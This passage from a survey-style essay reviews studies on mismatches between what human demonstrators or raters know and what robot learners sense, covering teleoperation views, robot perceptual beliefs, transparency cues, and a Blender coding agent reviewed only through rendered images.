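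The extra data narrowed the gap. A gap that came entirely from facts the learner never observes should have remained, because more data cannot supply those facts, according to the averaging argument in the first section. A decision tree can narrow the gap by going with the majority of its examples. Suppose a certain view of the tags usually calls for a left turn. Tag drivers turn left there 90% of the time, and video drivers only 60%, because they also react to things the tags don't show. With three examples from each group, the probability that the majority is "left" is 97% for the tag drivers and 65% for the video drivers. In a maze with five such junctions, the robot gets all five right 87% of the time if it learns from tag drivers and 11% if it learns from video drivers. With 101 examples per junction, these figures rise to almost 100% and about 90%.

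Majority voting works here because one action is usually right. If the walls had made left and right equally common, as at the fork in the road, the video-taught robot would have kept guessing. The narrowing gap therefore suggests that the tags were enough for much of the maze, and that the restricted display mainly reduced the amount of data needed. The wider gap in the new maze fits either explanation, since accidental links between tags and walls would fail there and simple driving rules would probably carry over.

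### When watching the robot misleads the teacher

An extra view can also harm teaching by confusing the teacher. Koenig, Takayama and Matarić (2010), in *Communication and knowledge sharing in human–robot interaction and learning from demonstration*, studied how seeing a robot and hearing sounds from it affected people's ability to teach it. Watching the robot could hinder people because they formed wrong ideas about how it worked and were distracted by its movements. The sounds helped because they carried information about the robot's internal state.

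A maze driver could understand the robot perfectly and still steer by a wall that it couldn't use. Koenig and colleagues found a different problem, in which teachers misunderstood the robot itself. Taking away the teacher's view can only partly fix this, because someone who can't see the robot has fewer misleading impressions but still doesn't know what it has registered. The sound cues addressed that gap in knowledge directly, as do displays of a robot's model of its surroundings.

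### What the operator of a robot arm sees

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely, often to record demonstrations, but operators of robot arms have commonly sat near the arm. *Open-TeleVision* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares its system with ten earlier ones, all of which let the operator watch the scene directly, at least as one option. Watching directly avoids video delay and gives the operator natural depth perception and a full view of the room.

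The drawback is that the recording may not contain everything the operator relied on. Cheng and colleagues therefore put a pair of cameras on a humanoid robot's movable neck, which follows the operator's head, and showed the operator the stereo video in a virtual-reality (VR) headset. The robot learns to control its neck as well as its arms. Policies trained this way worked on four tasks, including sorting drinks cans and folding a towel. But the researchers did not train a comparison policy from operators who had watched directly, so the results are better evidence for the system as a whole than for restricting the operator's view.

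In *Vision in Action*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) took the idea further by using a six-jointed robot arm as the neck, so the camera could lean over and look into things. In one task, the robot opens a bag, looks inside and takes out an object. In another, it finds a cup on a shelf, passes it from one hand to the other and sets it on a saucer hidden under a second shelf. The policy using the moving head camera beat a policy using a fixed chest camera and two wrist cameras by an average of 45% in success rate.

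That figure compares cameras for the policy and keeps the operator's view the same. Xiong and colleagues recorded all the cameras during the same demonstrations and then chose which recordings to train on. The operators had worked from the head camera, so the chest-and-wrist policy had to reproduce choices based on pictures it never received. This makes the comparison a fair example of an information gap, but it doesn't show how well people would have taught if they too had seen only the chest and wrist camera views. They might have moved a wrist to look around the shelf, or they might have failed, because the shelf often hid the cup from those cameras completely.

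### A block outside the picture

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (November 2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, reports a comparison that varies the operator's view. A two-armed robot has to pick up a block that lies outside its initial camera view, using the nearer hand, and put it down elsewhere. The team collected demonstrations in three ways and used each set to fine-tune π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy that works from camera images and the robot's joint positions. They then tested each policy 30 times.

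| How the operator demonstrated | Policy chose the nearer arm | Policy picked and placed the block |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the scene directly and reached at once | 50% | 33% |
| Had the robot's view, already knew where the block was, and reached at once | 53% | 40% |
| Had the robot's view and made the robot lean over and look first | 100% | 60% |

The first row is the same problem as the fork in the road, except that the choice is between two arms. The operator saw the block and reached with the correct arm. The robot's images didn't show which arm to use, so the policy chose correctly half the time.

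In the second row, the operator had the same view as the robot, but this made almost no difference. The operator already knew where the block was, so they didn't need to look for it. That knowledge influenced their choice of arm, just as the direct view had. Restricting what a teacher sees therefore helps only if it also restricts what the teacher knows, and an operator who sets up the scene before each recording knows a lot about it.

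The third way of demonstrating adds the missing search. The robot leans over to bring the block into view before moving an arm, so the policy can copy the search as well as the reach. Arm choice improves by 47 percentage points over the second row (95% confidence interval 27 to 64), so chance is a poor explanation.

The evidence that searching improved the whole task is weaker. With 30 trials per policy, the difference between success rates of 60% and 40% has a rough 95% interval from −5 to 45 points. If the robot could succeed only with the nearer arm, the three policies succeeded in 10 of 15, 12 of 16 and 18 of 30 trials in which they chose that arm. Searching would then have led the robot to choose the nearer arm every time without improving its grasp.

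The Maniformer team also recommend the restricted view for finding faults in a recording set-up. Operators who see only the recorded camera feeds will quickly notice if those feeds don't show enough to make a decision. If they watch from beside the table instead, they can record hundreds of demonstrations before anyone discovers the problem.

### Pushing boxes with only the onboard camera

The closest modern parallel to the maze comes from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026) taught small wheeled robots to push 28 scattered blocks into a hole in the middle of a walled floor. Each robot has one forward-facing camera and cannot communicate with the others. An operator drove a single robot with a joystick to provide the demonstrations, and copies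 of the resulting policy then ran on 10 or 20 robots at once.

At first, the operator stood where they could see the whole floor, as is common in this kind of work. The researchers then collected a second dataset of the same size and make-up, about an hour of driving, in which the operator could see only the live stream from the robot's camera. Every policy they trained on the second dataset did substantially better than its counterpart from the first.

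A likely reason is that an operator who can see the whole floor will turn the robot towards a block behind it while the robot's camera shows only a wall. An operator who sees only the camera feed has to turn the robot to look, and may take a longer route. Matsumoto and colleagues accept that such driving can be worse from an overall point of view. As in the maze, robots trained on the less efficient demonstrations performed better.

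The study has some of the same uncertainty as the maze study. One operator gave all the demonstrations for the task, so differences between people can't explain the result, but that person may have driven the robot more slowly or more simply with less to look at. Each score is an average of only three runs, although the improvement appeared in every policy the researchers compared.

Matsumoto and colleagues also tested a larger dataset, but only with the operator who saw everything. Tripling the data helped policies trained among stationary robots when 20 robots shared the floor, but it did little for policies trained among moving ones. The researchers concluded that improving how demonstrations are collected might help more than collecting a larger number of them.

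Policies that learned among moving robots did worse than those that learned among stationary ones, often because the robots got into traffic jams. The difference remained even when the operator was restricted to the camera's view, so it was not just because the operator had been dodging robots the camera couldn't see. Matsumoto and colleagues think the moving robots made the demonstrations less consistent.

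### The same picture is not the same information

Even when the operator and the robot receive identical video, the operator remembers more of it. The box-pushing policy worked from about the last second of video, shrunk to 96 by 72 pixels. An operator who saw a block near the far wall ten seconds earlier can drive back to it, but by then the policy's input no longer includes the block.

The can-sorting robots of Cheng and colleagues had this problem. They had to put red cans on the left and green cans on the right. One humanoid's hands left the can's colour visible, and it placed 88% of its cans correctly. The other's grippers hid most of the can from the camera, and it placed 60% correctly. The researchers estimate that the policy effectively had one second of memory. By the time the gripper had carried the can to the boxes, the picture that showed its colour was too old for the policy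 to use. The operator had seen the same pictures but remembered the colour.

A search is useful only if the policy still has its result when it acts. The Maniformer team say that the recorded image history has to include whatever the decision depended on. Xiong and colleagues' policy had no such memory, which they list as a limitation because a robot looking for a lime should remember where it has already looked. An operator could work around a short memory by keeping the important object in view until the action is over. For the gripper, this might mean turning the wrist so the camera sees the can just before the gripper releases it.

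Headsets introduce another difference between what the operator and the policy see. In Xiong and colleagues' study, the operators saw a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, made from the head camera's depth measurements and drawn separately for each eye, while the policy received a flat colour image. The operators could therefore see depth directly, while the policy had to infer it from the image.

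*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) examines this kind of difference in multi-fingered robot hands. It starts from the point that good demonstrations have to be consistent relative to what the policy observes. If an operator always closes the hand when a certain cue appears, but the policy doesn't receive that cue, the demonstrations are consistent to the operator but erratic given the policy's input. The researchers built an interface called PointHand that changes how the robot's hand looks to the operator while the policy receives the same set of points on the hand. A repeat of the maze study would likewise need to change the operator's cues without changing the learner's input.

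### What the restriction costs the operator

In principle, restricting the teacher to the robot's sensors doesn't limit how well the robot can learn. A robot that senses only tags can never do better than the best policy that uses only tags, so it can't use any advantage a driver gets from seeing the walls. But people don't drive by the best policy, because they get tired and dizzy and misjudge distances on a flat screen, and the robot copies the resulting mistakes.

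Depth, for example, helps the operator. Cheng and colleagues asked four people to do the same tasks with stereo video and again with video from one camera. They succeeded every time with stereo, but with one camera their average success rate fell to 71% when inserting cans into slots and 50% when unloading tubes from a box. Every task also took longer on average, with sorting ten cans going from 66 seconds to 91. If the robot will have only one camera, strict equality would mean limiting the operator to one camera too, and half of the unloading attempts would fail.

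It therefore matters what the operator uses the extra information for. If they pick the left arm because they can see a block that is off camera, the robot can't reproduce that choice, so taking away the operator's wider view helps the learner. But an operator who uses stereo vision to close the gripper at the right moment may be doing something the robot can learn from other cues, such as how large the can looks. Taking away stereo vision may then only make the demonstrations worse.

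A view fixed to the robot's head can also be unpleasant. *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation* (2026) compared four displays with the same controls. Participants performed best with a 3D model of the scene built from measured points plus a camera picture, and second best with the points alone. With a robot's-eye stereo view, they performed clearly worse than with either of these and had more dizziness and a higher workload. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), 24 pairs of people shared a space, and one person in each pair remotely operated extra robotic limbs. The operators navigated more efficiently and made fewer errors when they could switch from their partner's first-person view to a view from outside.

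Letting the operator move the camera recovers some of the loss. In *ViewVR* (2025), a robot head that followed the operator's head raised task success by 15% over a fixed one. But a mechanical neck lags behind a human one, and the mismatch can cause motion sickness. Xiong and colleagues' reconstruction was meant to solve this by having the computer redraw the scene immediately while the neck catches up. In a trial with eight people, it greatly reduced motion sickness compared with ordinary stereo video, and six of them preferred it, though the demonstrations took slightly longer.

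None of these display comparisons trained a policy on each group's demonstrations, so they measure only how the operators performed. In the maze study, drivers who used video were faster, but the robot learned less well from their demonstrations, which is a reason not to choose a display by operator performance alone.

Headset discomfort may limit long shifts. In the Maniformer team's tests, operators worked for an average of 62 minutes at an ordinary screen before they reported discomfort, and for 19 minutes in a VR headset. These averages leave out four short sessions, two with headsets and two with a 3D screen. Including the headset sessions would lower the headset average to about 16 minutes. The team suggests using an ordinary screen that shows operators only the camera views the policy receives.

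Any remote view also adds delay. The Maniformer team measured how long people took to move a simulated robot hand to a target 2 cm across. An extra 200 milliseconds between command and movement doubled the time, from about 13 seconds to 26, and an extra 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62. People overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and then corrected themselves. Once the total delay was below about 100 milliseconds, reducing it further made little difference.

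The robot learns these corrections along with the task. When the Maniformer team trained policies on demonstrations with detours, the policies kept about 90% of the extra distance. With detours in 80% of the data, the robot worked 29% more slowly. A poor remote view can thus add a new fault to the demonstrations while removing the old one. The team advises rejecting wasted movements and keeping those that gather information, but a reviewer has to tell them apart. A robot that leans over a box may be looking for the block, or its operator may be waiting for the video to catch up.

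Practice reduces some of these problems. Six operators who collected data on ordinary screens went from roughly 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. The maze drivers gave about two demonstrations each, so their slow driving probably overstates how much a restricted view would slow a full-time operator.

### Giving the robot more to work with

The other way to close the gap is to give the robot the information its teacher uses. In the maze, that would have required software that could recognise walls. Today's policies usually use the whole camera image, so an operator watching the same video no longer has the large advantage that the 2011 drivers had over a robot that could use only tags. The remaining differences mostly concern what lies outside the frame, what happened earlier and what the operator can feel.

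Better sensing often helps a policy, but extra cameras can also hurt it. When Cheng and colleagues gave their policy one camera image instead of two, the humanoid with hands picked up 46% of the cans instead of 92%. Its demonstrators had relied on stereo vision, which the policy lacked without the second image. By contrast, when Xiong and colleagues added two wrist cameras to their policy's head camera, success fell by an average of 18.33%. The operators had completed every demonstration using only the head view. The researchers suggest that the wrist images, which objects often blocked, mostly gave the policy irrelevant details to fit when it had few training examples.

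The display that suits people best may not suit the policy. Scenes built from measured points made teleoperation easier for the participants in *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation*. But when Xiong and colleagues trained a policy on such points instead of ordinary images, it did worse on all three tasks and failed completely at the bag task. They attributed this to the image-based policy's use of a vision model that had already been trained on a large collection of pictures.

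Engineers can also move the robot's camera to match the teacher's viewpoint. Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026), in *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, recorded people doing tasks with their own hands while wearing a head camera, and placed the robot's camera at a similar height and angle. Adding five hours of these recordings to five hours of robot demonstrations doubled success at putting objects in a container in unfamiliar scenes, from 20% to 40%. In familiar scenes, success fell from 70% to 60%. The study didn't test mismatched cameras, so we can't tell how much the alignment contributed. But the researchers once spent hours investigating bad results before finding that a bump had knocked the camera mount slightly out of line.

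A head camera records roughly what a person could see, but not what their fingers felt. In teleoperation, the operator often can't feel what the robot touches either. Cheng and colleagues' system had no touch feedback, which they consider a serious gap because people rely on touch most when a hand blocks their view. For delicate work, the Maniformer team recommend devices that push back against the operator's hand. But the π0.5 policies in their experiments received only images and joint positions. If an operator stops pushing because they feel resistance that the policy cannot detect, the device has given the operator information that the policy lacks.

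The Maniformer team's experiments with force control suggest a way around this. A robot under ordinary position control tries to reach the commanded position however hard it has to push, whereas a robot under force control yields when it meets resistance. With an experienced operator, force control succeeded in all 30 attempts at each of four tasks. Position control also succeeded every time at stacking blocks, but only 83% of the time at opening a door and 80% at wiping a whiteboard. In typical recordings, the peak force on the door was 120.5 newtons under position control and 34.6 under force control. The team tested the two modes only with the operator and did not train policies to compare them. But the robot's controller adjusts to resistance itself, so neither the operator nor the policy has to feel the door's resistance to open it.

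## Telling what a robot has seen, and robots that show it

The maze experiment limited its drivers to what the robot could sense. Someone in the same room as a robot can see and hear things the robot can't, so they have to judge what it has perceived. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of people misjudging this. A robot is tidying the middle of a long table when someone asks it to pass a cup from one end. People expect the robot to know about the cup because they can see it themselves. But a robot's camera typically covers less than 60 degrees from side to side, compared with more than 180 for a person, and this robot hasn't turned its head toward the cup. A rater would probably mark it down for failing at a simple request.

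The rater has misjudged the robot's perceptual beliefs, meaning what it takes to be true about its surroundings based on what it has perceived.

### Where will the robot point?

Psychologists use the false-belief task to study how people keep track of someone else's beliefs. In a common version for children, a puppet puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and then someone moves the toy to a box. The child predicts where the puppet will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, and a child who picks the box is relying on their own knowledge, not the puppet's. Another version uses an eye tracker instead of a question. Viewers tend to glance where they expect something to happen, so researchers can infer their predictions from their glances.

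Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, adapted the eye-tracking version to a humanoid robot called Pepper and tested 155 people in four experiments. In their videos, an experimenter puts a ball in one of two baskets in front of the robot, draws a curtain, silently moves the ball to the other basket and asks the robot where it is. The robot answers by pointing with one arm. Just before it points, viewers should glance at the arm on the ball's new side if they think the robot saw the move, and at the other arm if they think it didn't.

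With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 recorded glances went to the arm on the old side, as they presumably would for a person who couldn't see the move. With a clear shower curtain, 4 of 10 went there. Viewers may have been unsure whether the robot could see through clear plastic, but ten glances are too few to tell. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from 12% to 74%. Across the study, the eye tracker recorded a glance at either arm in only about 38% of cases.

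The robot in the videos had no working vision, so neither prediction was right or wrong. The results show what people assume when they first meet a robot. Their assumption about the blackout curtain would be wrong about a robot that could sense through cloth.

A version with noisy containers tested whether people expect a robot to work out from sounds where the ball has gone. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people do, since all eight recorded glances went the same way. But they report that these glances went to the left arm, and they define a glance to the left as meaning that the viewer thought the robot had *not* heard the move. One of the two must be a mistake, so this experiment is weak evidence about hearing.

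People learned from watching. The viewers of both curtain videos saw four more rounds, in which the robot behind the blackout curtain always pointed to the ball and the one behind the clear curtain failed to. Viewers predicted correctly 26% of the time in the first round, before seeing the robot answer, then 64% in the second round and 73%, 75% and 69% in the next three. Most of the improvement came from a single observation. However, a viewer could have improved by using a rule such as "it always picks the wrong basket", which wouldn't help with a different obstacle.

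Explaining the robot's senses in advance had a less certain effect. In the last experiment, 32 people read a statement before each video, for example that the robot could see through things that are opaque to humans, and 33 people read nothing. The informed group predicted correctly in 24 of 38 cases (63%) and the other group in 16 of 36 (44%). Thellman and Ziemke found no significant overall effect and suggest that verbal information may have limited value. But the rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 41 percentage points, so a substantial benefit remains possible. For the blackout curtain alone, the statement helped significantly, by 42 points.

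### Why robots are harder to judge than people

People can often estimate what another person has seen by imagining themselves in the same position, because human senses are much alike. Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (2021), argue that most people who deal with a robot don't understand its perceptual system well enough to judge what it knows. They then have trouble talking to it about objects or adapting to events around it, because it perceives their shared surroundings differently.

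Thellman and Ziemke point out in their earlier paper that robots' abilities vary widely and that people usually can't infer them from how a robot looks. People therefore don't know when or how a robot's senses will differ from their own. Pepper has two eyes in a human-looking face, but its camera covers only 54.4 degrees. Other robots have senses that people lack, such as a thermal camera or a laser scanner that measures distance.

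### Five weeks with a robot on the ward

In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) tested whether long contact with a robot solves the problem. They studied 31 nurses and nursing assistants in a rehabilitation unit for mostly elderly patients. For five weeks, a robot patrolled the rooms and sent alerts to the staff's phones when it detected someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. The staff didn't train the robot, but like many raters, they saw a lot of its behaviour and little of what produced it.

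The researchers repeatedly asked the staff six multiple-choice questions about the robot, such as how it detects a closed door, and asked how sure they were of each answer. They converted both accuracy and certainty to scores from 0 to 1. With five options per question, random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.2.

Nineteen people answered questions just before and just after an introductory tutorial. On the topics it covered, their accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.42 and their certainty from 0.14 to 0.53. On the topics it didn't cover, their certainty also rose, from 0.16 to 0.41, but their accuracy rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, which could easily be chance.

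The same thing happened during the five weeks. Staff who spent more hours logged in to the robot's app were surer of their answers about features they had no way of learning about (a correlation of 0.30), but less accurate (−0.40). On features they could have learned about, certainty rose strongly with use (0.62), while accuracy showed no clear trend (0.10).

These correlations are less reliable than they look, because the 67 questionnaires came from at most 31 people, and those people chose how much to use the app. When the researchers compared people by weeks worked instead, certainty again rose more than accuracy, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

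Gebellí and colleagues think that wrong ideas persisted because nothing corrected them. For example, the robot would conclude that a door was closed if it found no path into the room. A nurse who thought it looked for a door handle could work beside it for a month without learning otherwise, unless they pressed a button in the app to ask for an explanation. Thellman and Ziemke's viewers improved within minutes because the robot's pointing showed them after every round whether their prediction was right. Experience with a robot seems to help if it includes that kind of feedback. Without it, a rater's confidence is a poor guide to whether they understand what they are rating.

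### Marking the edge of the robot's view

Wang and colleagues tried to supply the missing information with an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view of the room. They asked 41 people to assemble a model aeroplane with screws and tools that lay on a table in front of the robot Pepper. Participants asked the robot to hand them each item they thought it could see, and said they would fetch the others themselves. The headset showed either one of four markings or none.

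| Marking | Correct judgements | Average time | Average confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 s | 5.7 |
| Eye sockets deepened to match the camera's angle | 85% | 11.0 s | 5.6 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s | 5.3 |
| Panels running from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 s | 6.2 |
| Blocks on the table at the edges of the view | 95% | 11.4 s | 5.9 |

Each person made one judgement per marking and saw only one of the last two markings, so 95% means 19 correct answers out of 20. The difference from the unmarked robot, where 27 of 41 people were right, is still unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for some of the other markings is weaker. With blocks beside the eyes, 29 of 41 people were right. Wang and colleagues say that all four markings improved accuracy, but their statistical tests compared each one with 50% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing, not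 with the unmarked robot.

The panels were supposed to block off the areas the robot couldn't see, but the headset's graphics are semi-transparent, so objects behind the panels stayed visible. The four people who got this condition wrong mistook the panels for beams of light and thought the robot could see whatever they covered.

People's confidence hardly varied, although their accuracy ranged from 66% to 95%.

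The trial measured only whether people understood the robot's view, and nobody taught the robot anything. This kind of marking could suit demonstrations, because teachers would keep their own view for moving accurately and could also tell which objects the robot could not see. But a teacher may know where the robot's view ends and still reach out of habit for an object hidden from the robot, so researchers would need to compare policies trained on demonstrations with and without the marking.

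### A learner that looks before it acts

Even when the robot's field of view is perfectly marked, the teacher can't tell from it which object the robot is about to use or how settled its choice is. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, call the ways a learner can communicate its internal state "transparency". They suggest gesture, gaze and hesitation as signals that people understand intuitively.

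In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal used Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a simulated robot learns to bake a cake by reinforcement learning. The player gives rewards and punishments by moving a coloured bar. They found that people changed how they taught as they formed an idea of the learner, and that people used rewards for guidance as well as feedback. This creates a credit assignment problem. If a player gives a reward to encourage the robot to pick up the bowl next, an ordinary learner will credit whatever it has just done, which may have been putting down the spoon.

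A later version gave players a separate way to guide the robot towards an object. It also made the robot look at the objects it was considering before it acted, so it looked back and forth when several actions seemed about equally good. According to CogSci Summaries, players who saw this gaze gave less guidance when the robot was certain and more when it was uncertain.

That change in teaching should help, because guidance is wasted on a learner that already knows what to do. The MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page reports that the redesigned learner learned more quickly and effectively. But the redesign also included the guidance control and the ability to undo mistakes, so that result doesn't show how much the gaze contributed.

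A robot's gaze, like the written reasoning of a language model, is useful to a teacher only if it reflects what determines the action. The designers of a simulated robot can ensure this by computing its gaze from the same values used to select its action.

In related work, physical robots signaled their uncertainty while people taught them. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) programmed a robot, Simon, to use gestures to ask about demonstrations, and pilot data suggested that this could make teaching more accurate and efficient. In *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Cakmak (2009) report that transparency helped another robot, Junior, limit errors while people taught it.

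### Predicting the teacher's next move

A player in Sophie's Kitchen can watch the robot try things, but in learning from demonstration, the person does the task and the robot may give no sign of what it has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) therefore had the learner predict each of the teacher's actions and show the prediction before the teacher acted.

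Their learner tries to work out the preferences behind the teacher's choices. It considers many possible sets of preferences θ and gives each a probability b(θ). When the teacher picks up an object in situation s, the learner predicts the action

â = the a that maximises Σ_θ P(a | s, θ) · b(θ).

The learner predicts what a teacher with each set of preferences would do, weights each prediction by how likely that set is, and picks the most probable action. It then moves or looks towards the place where it expects the object to go, more quickly when it is more confident. The teacher puts the object where it belongs, and the learner updates its probabilities.

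In an online study, 87 people taught such a learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. The teachers didn't know there were three kinds of learner: one started with no preference, one started with a strong preference for the nearest bin, and one couldn't represent shape at all. Everyone taught their learner once without feedback and then again with it.

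| Learner | Effect on the teacher's final estimate of the learner | Effect on teaching | Effect on the learner's final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | More accurate for both rules | No change reported | No difference |
| Strong preference for the nearest bin | No significant improvement | More outer-ring examples | Better |
| Unable to represent shape | More accurate for the outer-ring rule | More outer-ring examples, and more examples in total | Worse |

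Feedback improved the teachers' estimates of two of the three learners, but neither learned any better for it. The third learner did improve, although its teachers' final estimates had not become significantly more accurate. Its teaching changed because it kept predicting the nearest bin and teachers responded with examples that contradicted that prediction. Feedback always came second, so practice could have played a part, but practice alone should have helped the other learners too.

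The learner that couldn't represent shape resembles a robot without the right sensor. No set of examples can teach it the outer-ring rule. Its teachers saw it get these objects wrong and kept giving more examples until they realised that it would never learn. Its performance fell, perhaps because it tried to explain shape-based choices using the features it had and became less sure of the rule it could have learned. These teachers could learn from feedback only that they should stop, but someone can then add the missing feature or give the robot a different job. In simulations, an ideal teacher who considered several possible kinds of learner could also work out which feature was missing.

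Huang and colleagues then tried gaze on a real robot, a PR2, with 17 students and the learner that preferred the nearest bin. They didn't explain the gaze, and only nine participants realised that it reflected the robot's estimate of the sorting rule. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or mistook its glance at the bin in front of it for a nod. Feedback led to more outer-ring examples and better learning among the nine, but did neither among the other eight. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the head movement was meant to show confidence. The groups are tiny, and the people who worked out the gaze may already have been more attentive teachers, but telling people what a signal means is an easy precaution.

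### Showing what the robot would do elsewhere

A prediction about one object is a small sample of what a robot has learned. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) gave teachers a much larger sample. They asked 30 people with no background in robotics to guide a small robot arm by hand through a flat maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone. In one condition, after every demonstration, a screen showed the path the robot would now take from each of 140 starting points, in green if it would succeed and red if it would fail.

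The display deals with two opposite mistakes. A teacher who overestimates the robot stops too early and leaves some starting points uncovered. A teacher who underestimates it repeats things it can already do. Sena and Howard measure the result with two quantities:

coverage = situations the robot can handle / all situations in the task

efficiency = coverage / number of demonstrations

The median efficiency was 7.6% without the display and 13.4% with it. A teacher who reaches 90% coverage would therefore need about seven demonstrations instead of about twelve. A set of rules about where to demonstrate next raised the median to 14.0%, but the further gain was not significant. The participants taught under all three conditions one after another, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

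A second experiment avoided this problem by putting people in separate groups. At a plant nursery, 36 workers taught a full-sized robot arm to pick plants out of a tray with 100 positions and drop them in a bin. A screen full of paths would have been confusing, so the robot showed what it had learned by doing the task. One group saw it perform only after each teaching session. Another saw it repeat the pick they had just demonstrated, and a third chose which plants it should try. The fourth saw it try the four corners and the centre of the tray after every demonstration.

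Average efficiency was 12.8%, 13.9% and 15.3% in the first three groups and 23.5% in the fourth. A teacher who watches the robot repeat a lesson learns nothing about how it will handle other plants. Letting teachers pick the tests didn't help much either, probably because they didn't know where the robot would fail. Sena and Howard describe the gains in their two experiments as improvements of about 180% and 169%, but these figures are ratios, meaning that efficiency was about 1.8 times as high with the display in the maze and 1.7 times as high with the five tests at the nursery.

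These results go further than most because coverage depends on what the robot can do after the lesson. But efficiency combines that with the teacher's effort. A robot that can pick 40 plants after two demonstrations scores 20%, and one that can pick 90 after ten scores 9%, although most growers would rather have the second robot. Efficiency also leaves out the time spent watching. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so five tests added about two minutes to every demonstration.

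### When the robot sees what the teacher can't

These interfaces all give the teacher information about the robot. *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) instead describes a robot, Leonardo, with a model of what its teacher can see. In the paper's example, a person wants to teach Leonardo to turn on all the buttons on a table, but barriers hide two blue ones from the person, who turns on the rest and thinks the job is done. Leonardo can see that two buttons are still off, so the lesson looks like "turn on the buttons that we can both see".

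Leonardo keeps two sets of beliefs about the table. It builds one from everything its cameras detect and the other, with the same software, from only what the person could have observed from where they are standing. If a button changes while a barrier hides it from the person, the second set keeps the old state, as the person's own beliefs would. When the two sets lead to different conclusions about the goal, the robot points to a hidden button and looks at the person. In the example, the person then removes the barrier and confirms that the blue buttons count too.

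Breazeal and colleagues present this as a demonstration and report no trial measuring how much it helps. The four buttons and clear sight lines made it unusually easy to tell what the person could see. People may already assume that robots allow for what a person cannot see. *The challenges of first-and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023) reports that people interpret robots partly by attributing to them beliefs about other beliefs, and argues that robots have no functional equivalent. A teacher whose view is blocked might therefore expect a robot to allow for it, and so not mention it.

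### How people would teach if the robot weren't reacting

In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) object to drawing conclusions about human teaching from interactive studies. They argue that teachers who see a robot misinterpret their signals adjust those signals to compensate, and that researchers then mistake this way of coping with a particular robot, which they call a "Reactive Mask", for the way people naturally teach.

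Hilpert and colleagues showed 34 people six videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One was a cleaning robot that had to avoid furniture, and the other was an arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. After each video, participants wrote how they would help the robot learn the task better. The researchers sorted the 204 answers by what had prompted the intervention, what it was meant to achieve, what signal the person would use and what overall strategy they followed. They named the resulting framework TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies.

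Many answers fitted existing interfaces, such as rewards, corrections and demonstrations, but others didn't. Some participants wanted to tell the robot where the furniture was or what its goal was, as if it could take in facts directly. Some wanted to rearrange the room, and some wanted to leave the robot alone.

The objection is reasonable for claims about how people naturally teach, but it matters less for judging an interface. If teachers will have to use a reward bar, they should be tested with one, along with whatever adjustments it provokes. Some of the interfaces in the studies above are meant to provoke such adjustments. Huang and colleagues' teachers gave more outer-ring examples because they were reacting to the robot's mistakes. The TOSS study had no group that taught a live robot, so it can't show how large the distortion is. It records what people say they would do when they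 can ask for anything and never find out whether it works.

Even so, several of its participants proposed changing the robot itself, for example by giving it a sensor to detect large objects or the ability to map the room. Most teaching interfaces don't allow this. Only such a change would have helped the learner that couldn't represent shape, but its teachers could give it nothing except more examples.

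## A coding agent judged only by its pictures

Like the teachers of the robot that couldn't represent shape, people who review only a program's output can see its mistakes but not their cause. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) studied a coding agent that wrote scripts for 3D scenes while one person commented only on the finished pictures. The agent kept failing even when the comments were accurate.

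### Four steps and four criteria

The agent worked in Blender, a 3D graphics program that scripts can control. It had to build a scene with a house in the middle, two or three trees and one or two cars, using ready-made models of each. It began with no functions of its own.

In each cycle, the coding agent wrote a script, and an execution agent ran it and rendered a picture. The rater commented on the picture without seeing the code. A review agent then saved the functions that had worked to a library for the next cycle. The coding agent therefore learned from the comments and the growing library, while the underlying model, Claude, was not retrained. Wang and Wang had the rater judge pictures to keep the workload low, since judging a picture takes much less effort than reading code.

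The rater judged each scene on four criteria:

- object completeness: the house, trees and cars are all there
- ground contact: everything rests on the ground
- collision avoidance: no object overlaps another
- scale plausibility: the objects have believable sizes

A run was a full success only if it met all four. Wang and Wang compared four groups of runs with different instructions.

| Group | What the instructions supplied | Amount of testing | Result |
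|---|---|---|---|
| A | General goals for the scene | 2 cycles of 5 runs | 0 of 10 full successes |
| B | Numerical limits, such as ranges for size | 2 cycles of 5 runs | 0 of 10 full successes |
| C | Named algorithms, including one for detecting collisions | 2 cycles of 5 runs | 0 of 10 full successes |
| D | A rule to leave the ground out of collision checks | 3 separate tests | Converged within 3 cycles in every test |

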